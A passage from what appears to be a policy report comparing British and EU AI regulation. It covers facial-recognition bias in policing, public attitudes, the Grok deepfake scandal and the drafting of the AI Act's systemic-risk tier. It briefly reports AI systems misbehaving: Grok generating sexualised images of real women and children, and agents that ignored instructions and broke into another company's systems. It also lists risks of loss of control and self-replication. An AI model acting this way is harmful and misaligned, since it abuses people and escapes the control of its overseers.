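| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black men was 0.4 per cent, so the high figure for Black people came almost entirely from women. White women had a rate of 0.1 per cent. The difference between Asian and Black people was not statistically significant, but the difference between white people and the other two groups was. People under 42 also got more wrong matches than older people.

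A wrong match hurts the person the software picks out of the database, who is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photograph. The number of Black women harmed therefore depends partly on how often the police search for Black women. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37 per cent of the top wrong matches when the testers gave all six groups equal weight, and 9 per cent when they weighted the searches by arrest figures. But Black women accounted for only about 1 per cent of those arrests, so they were still heavily over-represented. The laboratory did not test whether the officers who review the matches would catch the errors.

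The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not publish the threshold that the police use, but it disclosed that the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at that threshold. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large, so the circumstances were probably less limited than the Home Office suggested.

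### What the police did about it

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The council's leaders learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the next month.

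No one told the data-protection regulator, the ICO, about the bias either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said she had heard of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this disappointing.

This evidence complicates both sides of the argument. A country indifferent to discrimination would not have commissioned the test or published the results. However, the police had a fix that worked, though it produced fewer leads, and they chose not to use it.

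Their defence was that officers check every match before acting on it. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches on the national database. In January 2026 a retrospective search wrongly linked Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Although an officer looked at the pictures first, police arrested Choudhury and held him for nearly ten hours. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Thames Valley Police later acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest.

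The courts have not always sided with critics of the police. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson, whom the force's cameras had mistaken for his brother, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The judges found that the force's revised policy put sufficient legal limits on the technology's use.

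Police inspectors were more critical of retrospective searches. In a report published in November 2026, they made 16 recommendations and found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that, in a separate Home Office survey, about a third of users were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity, which it does not. Big Brother Watch complained that the police were still running the biased algorithm.

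The government promised a law that month. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police will have to use technology that has passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. From 2027, forces will be able to introduce replacement software that the Home Office says is free of bias. The Home Office had planned to start trying this software in operations early in 2026.

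These would be binding duties concerning fundamental rights, but so far they are only intentions. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), its formal response to a public consultation, describes them as "high-level proposals".

### What people in Britain worry about

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have asked the public about uses of AI much like these. Their survey, *How do people feel about AI?*, drew on a standing panel of randomly selected people. Of the 5,650 people invited, 3,513 answered between 25 October and 24 November 2024, mostly online, with 222 by telephone. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the British population.

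They asked about eight specific uses of AI rather than AI in general. Driverless cars worried the most people (75 per cent), followed by mental-health chatbots (63 per cent), AI that assesses welfare claims (59 per cent) and robotic care assistants (58 per cent). General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT worried 47 per cent.

In the survey, 39 per cent of respondents were concerned about police facial recognition and 91 per cent thought it beneficial, so ministers have little reason to fear that voters will punish them for expanding it. Concern was higher among Black respondents, at 57 per cent, and Asian respondents, at 52 per cent. Both groups also had higher rates of wrong matches in the laboratory's test, whose results came out a year after the survey.

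The share of people concerned about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44 per cent in the 2022/23 survey to 59 per cent in the next. Yet only 18 per cent had heard of this use before the researchers described it, which suggests that the government's register has not reached many of the people it is for.

In the most quoted result, 72 per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the earlier survey. People could pick several answers, and 65 per cent chose a way to appeal against AI decisions. The rise is less certain than it looks, because the earlier survey left out Northern Ireland, asked different people and had a different mix of respondents. The researchers treat such comparisons as signs of a trend, not proof of change.

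In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), Octavia Field Reid, one of its associate directors, contrasted the demand for regulation with the government's "current inaction" on legislation. The survey supports her claim about demand. It cannot show whether the British fear discrimination more than catastrophe, because none of the eight uses of AI it covered involved biological weapons or a system that escapes control. It also had no respondents on the continent. But British people evidently have many worries about AI that were not on the Bletchley agenda.

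### A treaty and a call for a law

On 5 September 2024 Britain, the EU and Norway signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Britain had welcomed at Bletchley. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights throughout their use and to give people a way to challenge the results. It binds public authorities more tightly than private companies and exempts national security.

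Britain and the EU signed the same treaty on rights, which counts directly against the strong claim. But a country has to ratify a treaty before it is fully bound by it, and Britain was slow to do so. *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025), a summary of evidence that the European civil-society group ECNL gave to a British parliamentary inquiry, was still urging the government to speed up ratification that December.

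The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses of Parliament and several parties, published the conclusions of its inquiry in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to an effective remedy, and found that existing law does not protect people well enough.

One reason is that British law mostly applies once somebody puts an AI system to use, so responsibility falls on the employer or police force, not the company that designed it. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to block it. People wronged by a system may not know that AI played any part in the decision. The committee wanted a new AI law covering the whole chain from developer to user, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator able to enforce them.

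Several of these ideas resemble the EU's. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* quotes a lawyer, Sophie Sheldon, who described one possible outcome as "a more EU AI Act-style framework". But Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, said in its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that no country had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose, so he was not offering the EU as a model.

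The committee also treated loss of control as a human-rights problem. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that it discussed AI systems that ignore instructions, citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The members proposed bans on subliminal techniques, on systems that infer people's emotions and on some uses of biometric data. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, they also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation. The inclusion of both emotion recognition and superintelligence among the proposed bans suggests that fears about human rights and fears about powerful AI are less separate than the usual account makes them.

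Not every witness thought new law was necessary. The data-protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". The committee cannot legislate, but it made 20 recommendations, to which ministers had two months to reply (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Kendall had already ruled out a single broad AI law.

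### The renaming of AISI and the missing AI law

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. The announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, along with crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse.

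This is the clearest British statement in support of the moderate claim. Ministers named a rights issue and said that their best-known AI body, AISI, would leave it to others. The practical loss was smaller than the symbolic one, because AISI never had the power to stop a biased system, and the data-protection and equality regulators kept their powers. But if those regulators are as short of money and expertise as the Tony Blair Institute found, leaving bias to them is unlikely to work well.

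The government's legislative plans had a similar slant. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that ministers had published an action plan with big ambitions for the use of AI and "no mention of human rights". The promised AI bill was late, and the government had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Even if ministers had kept their promise, the bill would have dealt with frontier AI and done little about biased hiring programs.

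The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 weakened existing protection against automated decisions by relaxing the limits on those a computer makes alone, though people keep the right to contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Backbenchers have introduced a series of bills to control AI, most recently an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but such bills rarely pass without government support. Parliament had still not legislated on AI when the human-rights committee reported, apart from laws on particular subjects such as the Online Safety Act.

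The binding rules that apply to AI in Britain protect rights more than they guard against catastrophe. A woman rejected by a biased hiring program can sue under equality law, and South Wales Police lost in court for not checking its software properly, but no developer has a legal duty to let AISI test a model. Britain has no general AI law, but this does not show that it cares less about bias than about catastrophe, because it has no law on frontier AI either.

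Britain therefore gives priority to catastrophic risks in its speeches, its summits and the work of AISI, but to rights in its law, even if enforcement is patchy. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has said that a Police Reform Bill will include the rules on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. If Parliament passes that bill before any frontier bill appears, Britain will require bias tests for police software while testing of the most powerful AI models remains voluntary.

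## The Grok image scandal under British and EU online safety law

In late 2025 and early 2026, British and EU authorities had to respond to the same event in the same weeks, whereas the Bletchley and Paris summits were more than a year apart. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was producing sexualised images of real people, including children, on his social network X. If the usual account were right, the EU would have treated this as an attack on people's rights, while Britain would have shown less interest.

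### What Grok produced

Users of X could get Grok to alter a photograph of a real person by typing a short instruction. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the flood of altered images began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then told Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. X did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

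AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, around the start of the flood of images. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of these were of women. Google's Gemini model classified about 2 per cent of the images as showing someone who looked 18 or younger.

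Estimates of the total vary. The Decoder gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated three million images of women and children, according to The News International's *EU to extend investigation into Grok, X recommenders’ systems under DSA* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Regulators have written only that some images "may amount to" child sexual abuse material.

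### What the two laws require

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. As Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains, an AI-generated image shared on a user-content service has the same legal status as a photograph.

The company must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, and update the assessment before making any significant change to the service. It must take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing the most serious material, including child sexual abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, and remove it quickly if it appears. Sites that children are likely to use have extra duties, such as age checks for pornography. Companies must also have particular regard to privacy law when they choose safety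 measures.

Ofcom judges whether a company's precautions were good enough, rather than ruling on individual posts. It lets the company respond to a provisional decision before making a final one. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, a court can order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

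The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms, which the European Commission supervises. X joined that group in April 2023. These platforms must identify, analyse and reduce "systemic risks", which in the DSA, unlike in the AI Act, means the harm a platform can do to society, for instance by spreading illegal content. They must report on these risks every year, and send the Commission a separate assessment before launching any feature that would critically affect those risks. The Commission can demand information, carry out inspections, order interim measures and impose fines.

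So X may have broken both laws if it gave Grok its image tools without first assessing how people would use them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports under the DSA mentioned Grok as a risk. One discussed child sexual abuse material but classed its spread as a "low risk item".

### Two investigations, both still open

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images "disgusting" and "unlawful", according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*.

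By then the Commission had ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports. The Commission opened its own case under the DSA on 26 January, and also widened an older investigation of X to cover the site's move to a Grok-based recommendation system. The Irish media regulator is helping because X has its EU base in Ireland (The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act* describes the procedure). Separately, French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a March *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle links to.

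Neither regulator has decided whether X broke the law. Ofcom said in an October update that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether to issue a provisional finding. During the investigation, it had discovered that some pornography on X was open to accounts that had not proved their users' age. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. On 3 December, Vergnolle still treated the Commission's case as undecided.

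Past fines do not show which regulator is tougher. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for failings such as misleading blue ticks and poor advertising transparency. Ofcom had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines by January, according to Mondaq, including one against an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Ofcom fined that site for failing to check users' ages, and the Act gave it no simple way to penalise the site for making the pictures.

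Vergnolle asks how the Commission can hope to enforce the DSA against disinformation or addictive design if it cannot secure consequences in a case about child abuse images, where the illegality is clearest. The same question applies to Ofcom. A year after the event, the evidence that either Britain or the EU protects people from this kind of harm is mainly investigations and new laws.

Britain and the EU both acted against an American company while Washington was hostile to European regulation of American tech firms. Musk accused Britain of looking for an excuse to censor. If Britain stayed out of the Paris statement partly to please the Trump administration, it did not show the same caution here. But Ofcom is independent of ministers, so its investigation is weak evidence of what they wanted.

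### What the laws left out

The Online Safety Act covered Grok when it posted images on X, but did not fully cover the separate Grok app. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases to answer them, and does not generate pornography. Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images created within the Grok app because of gaps in the Act's treatment of chatbots.

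Ofcom negotiated instead. The company, since renamed SpaceXAI, blocked users of the app from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes, and later blocked pornographic images for people in Britain. These concessions went further than Ofcom clearly had the power to require, but they did not reliably stop the abuse. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) says Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that the subjects had not consented.

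The DSA has a similar gap, since its duties fall on X as a platform. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has not yet settled the point. The rest of EU law dealt with deepfakes indirectly, as breaches of privacy or transparency, which an MEP quoted by Euronews (2026) called a "lacuna". Since August 2026 the AI Act has required labels on deepfakes, but a label does little for a woman when a fake nude picture of her is circulating.

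The Commission was at first unconvinced that it needed a new ban. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told MEPs that existing laws, above all the DSA, already ensured a degree of compliance. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he had wanted to stop reprimanding platforms and ban the technology behind the images.

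### The bans that followed

Before the scandal, the British Parliament had already made it a crime to create, or ask someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. The offence was in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also relaxed the limits on automated decisions. But ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, and Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the Grok controversy with prompting them to do so.

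In December 2025 ministers had also announced a ban on nudification tools. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) traces the ban to the government's strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment by a member of the House of Lords. The ban became law in April as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. A separate offence in that Act covers tools for generating images of child sexual abuse and carries a maximum sentence of five years.

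The EU acted later. Two committees of the European Parliament backed a ban by 101 votes to 9 on 18 March, with Grok as the immediate cause, and negotiators agreed on it in May. The ban became part of the Digital Omnibus, the law that also delayed several other protections for rights by postponing the AI Act's duties on hiring, credit and benefits systems.

| | British offence on nudification tools | EU ban |
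|---|---|---|
| Covers | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that a reasonable person would consider to be for creating fake intimate images | Selling an AI system made to create intimate images without consent or child abuse material, selling one without reasonable safeguards against this, or using one for it |
| Maximum penalty | Three years in prison, a fine or both | €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover |
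| Enforcement | Criminal courts | National authorities and the AI Office |
| In effect from | 29 June 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Both laws take account of a developer's precautions. In Britain, an accused person has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Under the EU ban, a system cannot be sold without reasonable safeguards. The EU ban therefore probably fits Grok better, since a prosecutor in Britain would first have to persuade a court that a general-purpose chatbot was "for" making fake intimate images. But British law can punish individuals more severely, including company directors who consented to the offence.

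The British government plans to put general-purpose chatbots under the Online Safety Act. Starmer promised in February to close "loopholes that put children at risk", Ziady reported for CNN. Sarah Jones told MPs in April that chatbots such as Grok would have to remove illegal images proactively or face enforcement by Ofcom (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). Parliament, however, gave ministers the power to write such rules instead of writing them itself. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, had complained in the Lords that the power did not define a chatbot and covered only illegal content, so it would miss other ways chatbots harm children.

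UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, summarising a Politico report, says that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the EU's ban. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. To fill some of the gap, the Commission used the DSA that day to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps out of their stores, search results and social networks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

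Britain and the EU both used binding law in the Grok case, and Britain's ban on the tools took effect five months before the EU's. The claim that Britain relies on voluntary testing while the EU legislates therefore does not describe this case well. Britain's reluctance to legislate on frontier AI evidently does not extend to AI in general.

### Safety, dignity and rights

British and EU politicians used much the same language. Announcing the British ban, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, promised to stop people using technology to "abuse, humiliate, and exploit" women and girls, according to Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered the EU's ban through the European Parliament, said the apps existed for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, mostly women (European Parliament's *AI Act*).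 The British government classed its measures as action against violence against women and girls, and Virkkunen called fake nudes "a form of gender-based violence". Von der Leyen spoke of consent and the protection of children.

The EU did talk more about rights. When the Commission opened its case, Virkkunen said it would establish whether X had treated the rights of European citizens as "collateral damage", according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). A Greek newspaper's explanation of the ban, Ta Nea's *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026), says fundamental rights, dignity, personal autonomy and privacy are at stake, as well as health and safety. In Britain, the Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026) also examined the new offence under the European Convention on Human Rights. But they were checking whether the law was compatible with the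 Convention, so their analysis is weak evidence of why ministers wanted it.

The formal investigations fit the stereotype less well. Ofcom's list of possible breaches names a right, because it includes a failure to have regard to users' privacy. The Commission's examples of systemic risk in the Grok case were illegal content, gender-based violence, and damage to physical and mental well-being, none of which is named as a right.

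A careful reader could perhaps guess whether a speech came from Britain or the EU by looking for the word "rights", but not from the danger it described. However, this comparison rests on a few quotations that journalists and press officers selected. Almost nobody in Britain or the EU defends fake nude pictures of children, so agreement here is weaker evidence than agreement on, say, facial recognition would be.

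### Whether online safety counts as AI policy

One could object that all this concerns online content, not AI. The Online Safety Act treats an AI-made picture like any other, and a country could police such pictures strictly while still seeing AI itself mainly as a catastrophic risk. The parliamentary timetable gives this objection some support. On 8 September 2026 Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, made a statement to the Commons on protecting children online. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) lists a separate debate on artificial superintelligence as the next item of business.

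The objection that online safety law regulates platforms rather than AI is a good reason not to use Ofcom's investigation as evidence of how Britain sees AI. It also applies to the Commission's investigation, because the DSA is a law about platforms too. The objection is much weaker against the offences on tools. A developer can commit the nudification offence by offering a program for sale, before anyone has used it to make a picture, and the law on child abuse image generators also targets the tool. British officials also don't always separate online safety from AI risk, since AISI's remit includes child sexual abuse.

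The episode therefore counts heavily against the strong claim, since Britain investigated and legislated against an AI harm unrelated to extinction or biological weapons. It barely weakens the moderate claim, because nobody had to choose between stopping these images and preparing for a catastrophe. It also suggests why the contrast can look sharper than it is. The EU put its ban in the AI Act, whereas Britain put its ban in a general crime law that also created an offence of assaulting shop workers, so someone comparing only the two sides' AI policies would miss the British ban.

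## How a systemic-risk tier entered the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the main evidence that the continent regulates AI to protect people's rights, and most of its rules do that. But its chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of the most powerful ones to look for dangers such as loss of control and help with making weapons. The Commission's original proposal did not include this chapter, and France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the chapter's main rules with self-regulation a few weeks before the final deal.

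### A law that ranks uses of AI

The Act sorts AI systems by how people use them and, according to the European Commission, ranks them by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. It bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are legal if their providers manage the risks, use good data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Many of these systems fall within eight sensitive areas, including education and law enforcement. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and deepfakes need labels. All other systems are free of obligations. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that these would make up 85 per cent of AI systems.

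The same software can therefore carry very different duties depending on its use. A language model that filters spam has none under this scheme, but the same model is high-risk when it ranks job applicants.

Legal scholars widely call the design rights-based. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, reject the label but document how common it is. The best-known scholar to use it is Anu Bradford, a law professor who argues that the EU builds its digital rules on fundamental rights and a fair market. The label has some basis, because a system can count as high-risk for threatening people's rights even if it can't injure anyone. Mei and Sag think the deeper motive is stability, since the EU has always had to hold together states with different laws and interests.

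Whichever reading is right, a law organised by uses is poorly suited to dangers that come from the model itself. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen has that ability whatever uses its developer intended.

### General-purpose AI, at first left out

The Commission adopted its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note prepared for the later negotiations. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the Future of Life Institute, where he is head of European policy, and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation that August. Uuk is not a neutral witness, because he helped to shape the rules that eventually filled the gap.

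The first Council text to address general-purpose AI came in November 2021 from Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows that the text would have kept such AI outside the Act unless somebody combined it with a high-risk application. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* also describes it as an exclusion, although Uuk treats it as an early hint that general-purpose AI needed its own treatment.

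France reversed this when it held the presidency. Its May 2022 text deleted the Slovenian article and brought into scope general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. The French presidency of the Council (2022) justified this as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". A small firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model cannot easily find out how that company trained it. Under the French text, the provider of the general-purpose system would have had to meet some requirements itself before putting the system on the market, and help the firm comply. This argument concerned fairness between companies and did not depend on AI being able to cause a catastrophe.

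EU governments unanimously adopted a joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position covered general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways and left the detailed requirements for the Commission to write later.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

The European Parliament went further in 2023. Its committees adopted a report with 771 amendments, and the full Parliament confirmed its position on 14 June. Parliament regulated "foundation models" instead of general-purpose *systems*. Foundation models are large models that developers train once and other companies then adapt. The duties Parliament set applied before anyone had built a product on the model, and Parliament wrote them into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source* notes that Parliament exempted open-source AI components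 but not open-source foundation models.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission first met on the day of the vote. They spent the summer on easier parts of the law and took up foundation models in October. At first they made progress on a graduated scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The systemic-risk tier developed from this scheme in the same autumn as the Bletchley summit.

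### The French, German and Italian paper

In mid-November, Italy, France and Germany opposed the scheme in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). Its central argument is that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose systems, which people put to particular uses, but for foundation models they opposed both "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach.

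They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails. The card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could create them after an observation period and an impact assessment if developers repeatedly breached the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, described the commitments as voluntary but binding, which shows how hard it was to say what would be compulsory.

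Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called the paper a U-turn. This is partly true of France. Eighteen months earlier it had proposed obligations for providers of general-purpose AI, but mainly where their systems might be put to high-risk uses. Parliament wanted rules for foundation models regardless of their use. Taylor Wessing attributes the change to pressure from domestic AI companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both building foundation models and competing with much larger American firms.

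The paper fits the usual account poorly in two ways. The three governments resisted the tier because they wanted European companies to be able to compete, not because they put rights first, and Amnesty International, a rights group, was among their critics. They also wanted much the same thing as Britain: commitments from developers, some outside checking and no penalties for the time being. Less than three weeks earlier, their leaders had backed the voluntary testing plan at Bletchley. So in November 2023 the main disagreement about means was between these three governments and the European Parliament, and Britain was on the governments' side.

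### The December deal

Spain, which then held the presidency, set out a draft compromise in a second Council of the EU note on 28 November. The draft kept the higher tier but let developers show that they met their duties by following an approved code of practice, as the final Act does. A footnote also suggested mentioning model cards. These were concessions to the three governments, though the draft backed the codes with legal duties.

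Negotiators changed the tier considerably between this draft and the final Act.

| | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harms named in the definition | To products, capital, services and society as a whole, including risks to national security, public policy and public health | To public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Computation that puts a model in the tier by presumption | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
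| Business users in the EU | 10,000 create a presumption of significant market impact | The number of users is one factor the Commission can consider |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk, which must also undergo adversarial testing |
| Source of the risks to assess | Sale and use | Development, sale and use |

The most revealing change is in the definition, which began with national security and public health and gained fundamental rights only in the last stage. Under the usual account, a European rule on powerful AI would start from rights and perhaps add security later. The drafts do not show who asked for fundamental rights to be added. The compute threshold also fell by a factor of ten, so it covered more models. But developers of less powerful models no longer had to evaluate them.

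The final round of talks began at 3 pm on 6 December, and negotiators had settled the rules on foundation models by the time they paused 22 hours later. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a text from that round, exempted open-source models from most duties but not from the higher tier's duties. The final Act also applies the higher tier's duties to open-source models.

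The negotiators reached a deal on the whole law on 9 December. The ambassadors of all 27 member states then approved it, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws*. They included the ambassadors of the three countries that had opposed the tier. Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* reports that 523 members of Parliament voted in favour. The Act entered into force that August.

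### Who pressed for the rules

Groups from both camps in the dispute about AI risk wanted binding rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, from the camp worried about catastrophe, had called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The AI Now Institute, which mostly studies harms AI is already causing, argued in a brief signed by many AI researchers for regulating general-purpose models "throughout the product cycle, not just at the application layer". On 29 November 2023 Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, told France, Germany and Italy not to give in to the industry's claim that the Act would curb innovation (ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023)).

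These groups could agree because a duty on the developer serves both purposes. If a model is biased against women, every hiring tool built on it may inherit that bias, and correcting the model is more efficient than correcting each tool. The same is true of a model that will give instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

However, the lobbying is weak evidence of what people on the continent feared, because the Future of Life Institute and the AI Now Institute are American and Amnesty has its headquarters in London. The elected politicians are better evidence. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the negotiations for the European Parliament, which insisted on including foundation models in the final text. Uuk thinks ChatGPT mattered less than people suppose, because others had already spotted the gap, but he accepts that it made the gap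 politically impossible to ignore.

### What counts as a systemic risk

The formal definition is Article 3(65), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
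- It can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model to the many products that other companies build on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 might no longer meet it in 2026, even though the model has not changed.

The systemic-risk tier covers threats to rights, but only very large ones. A model that passed the same bias on to thousands of hiring programs might qualify as a systemic risk, while a single biased hiring program would not, because it is a particular use and the Act's high-risk rules cover it.

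For specific dangers one has to turn to the recitals, the explanatory passages that open an EU law. Recitals impose no duties themselves, but they help courts and regulators to interpret the articles that do. The European Commission's *Recital 110* begins with broad kinds of harm, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists the dangers that "international approaches" had identified by then, in this order:

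1. deliberate misuse, and unintended problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions;
2. chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for instance because AI makes them easier to develop;
3. cyber-attacks;
4. models that use tools, which might let them control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
5. models that copy themselves or train other models;
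6. harmful bias and discrimination;
7. disinformation and loss of privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights;
8. a chain reaction of harm that could affect up to "an entire city".

The first five items would fit easily into a British government paper on frontier AI. Discrimination comes sixth, but the order may not mean much, because the EU's legislators borrowed most of the list from a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries had agreed in October 2023 through the Hiroshima process. Britain, France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7, and the EU takes part in its work. Britain and the EU had therefore endorsed nearly the same list of what the most powerful models might do just before the Bletchley summit.

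### Which models cross the threshold

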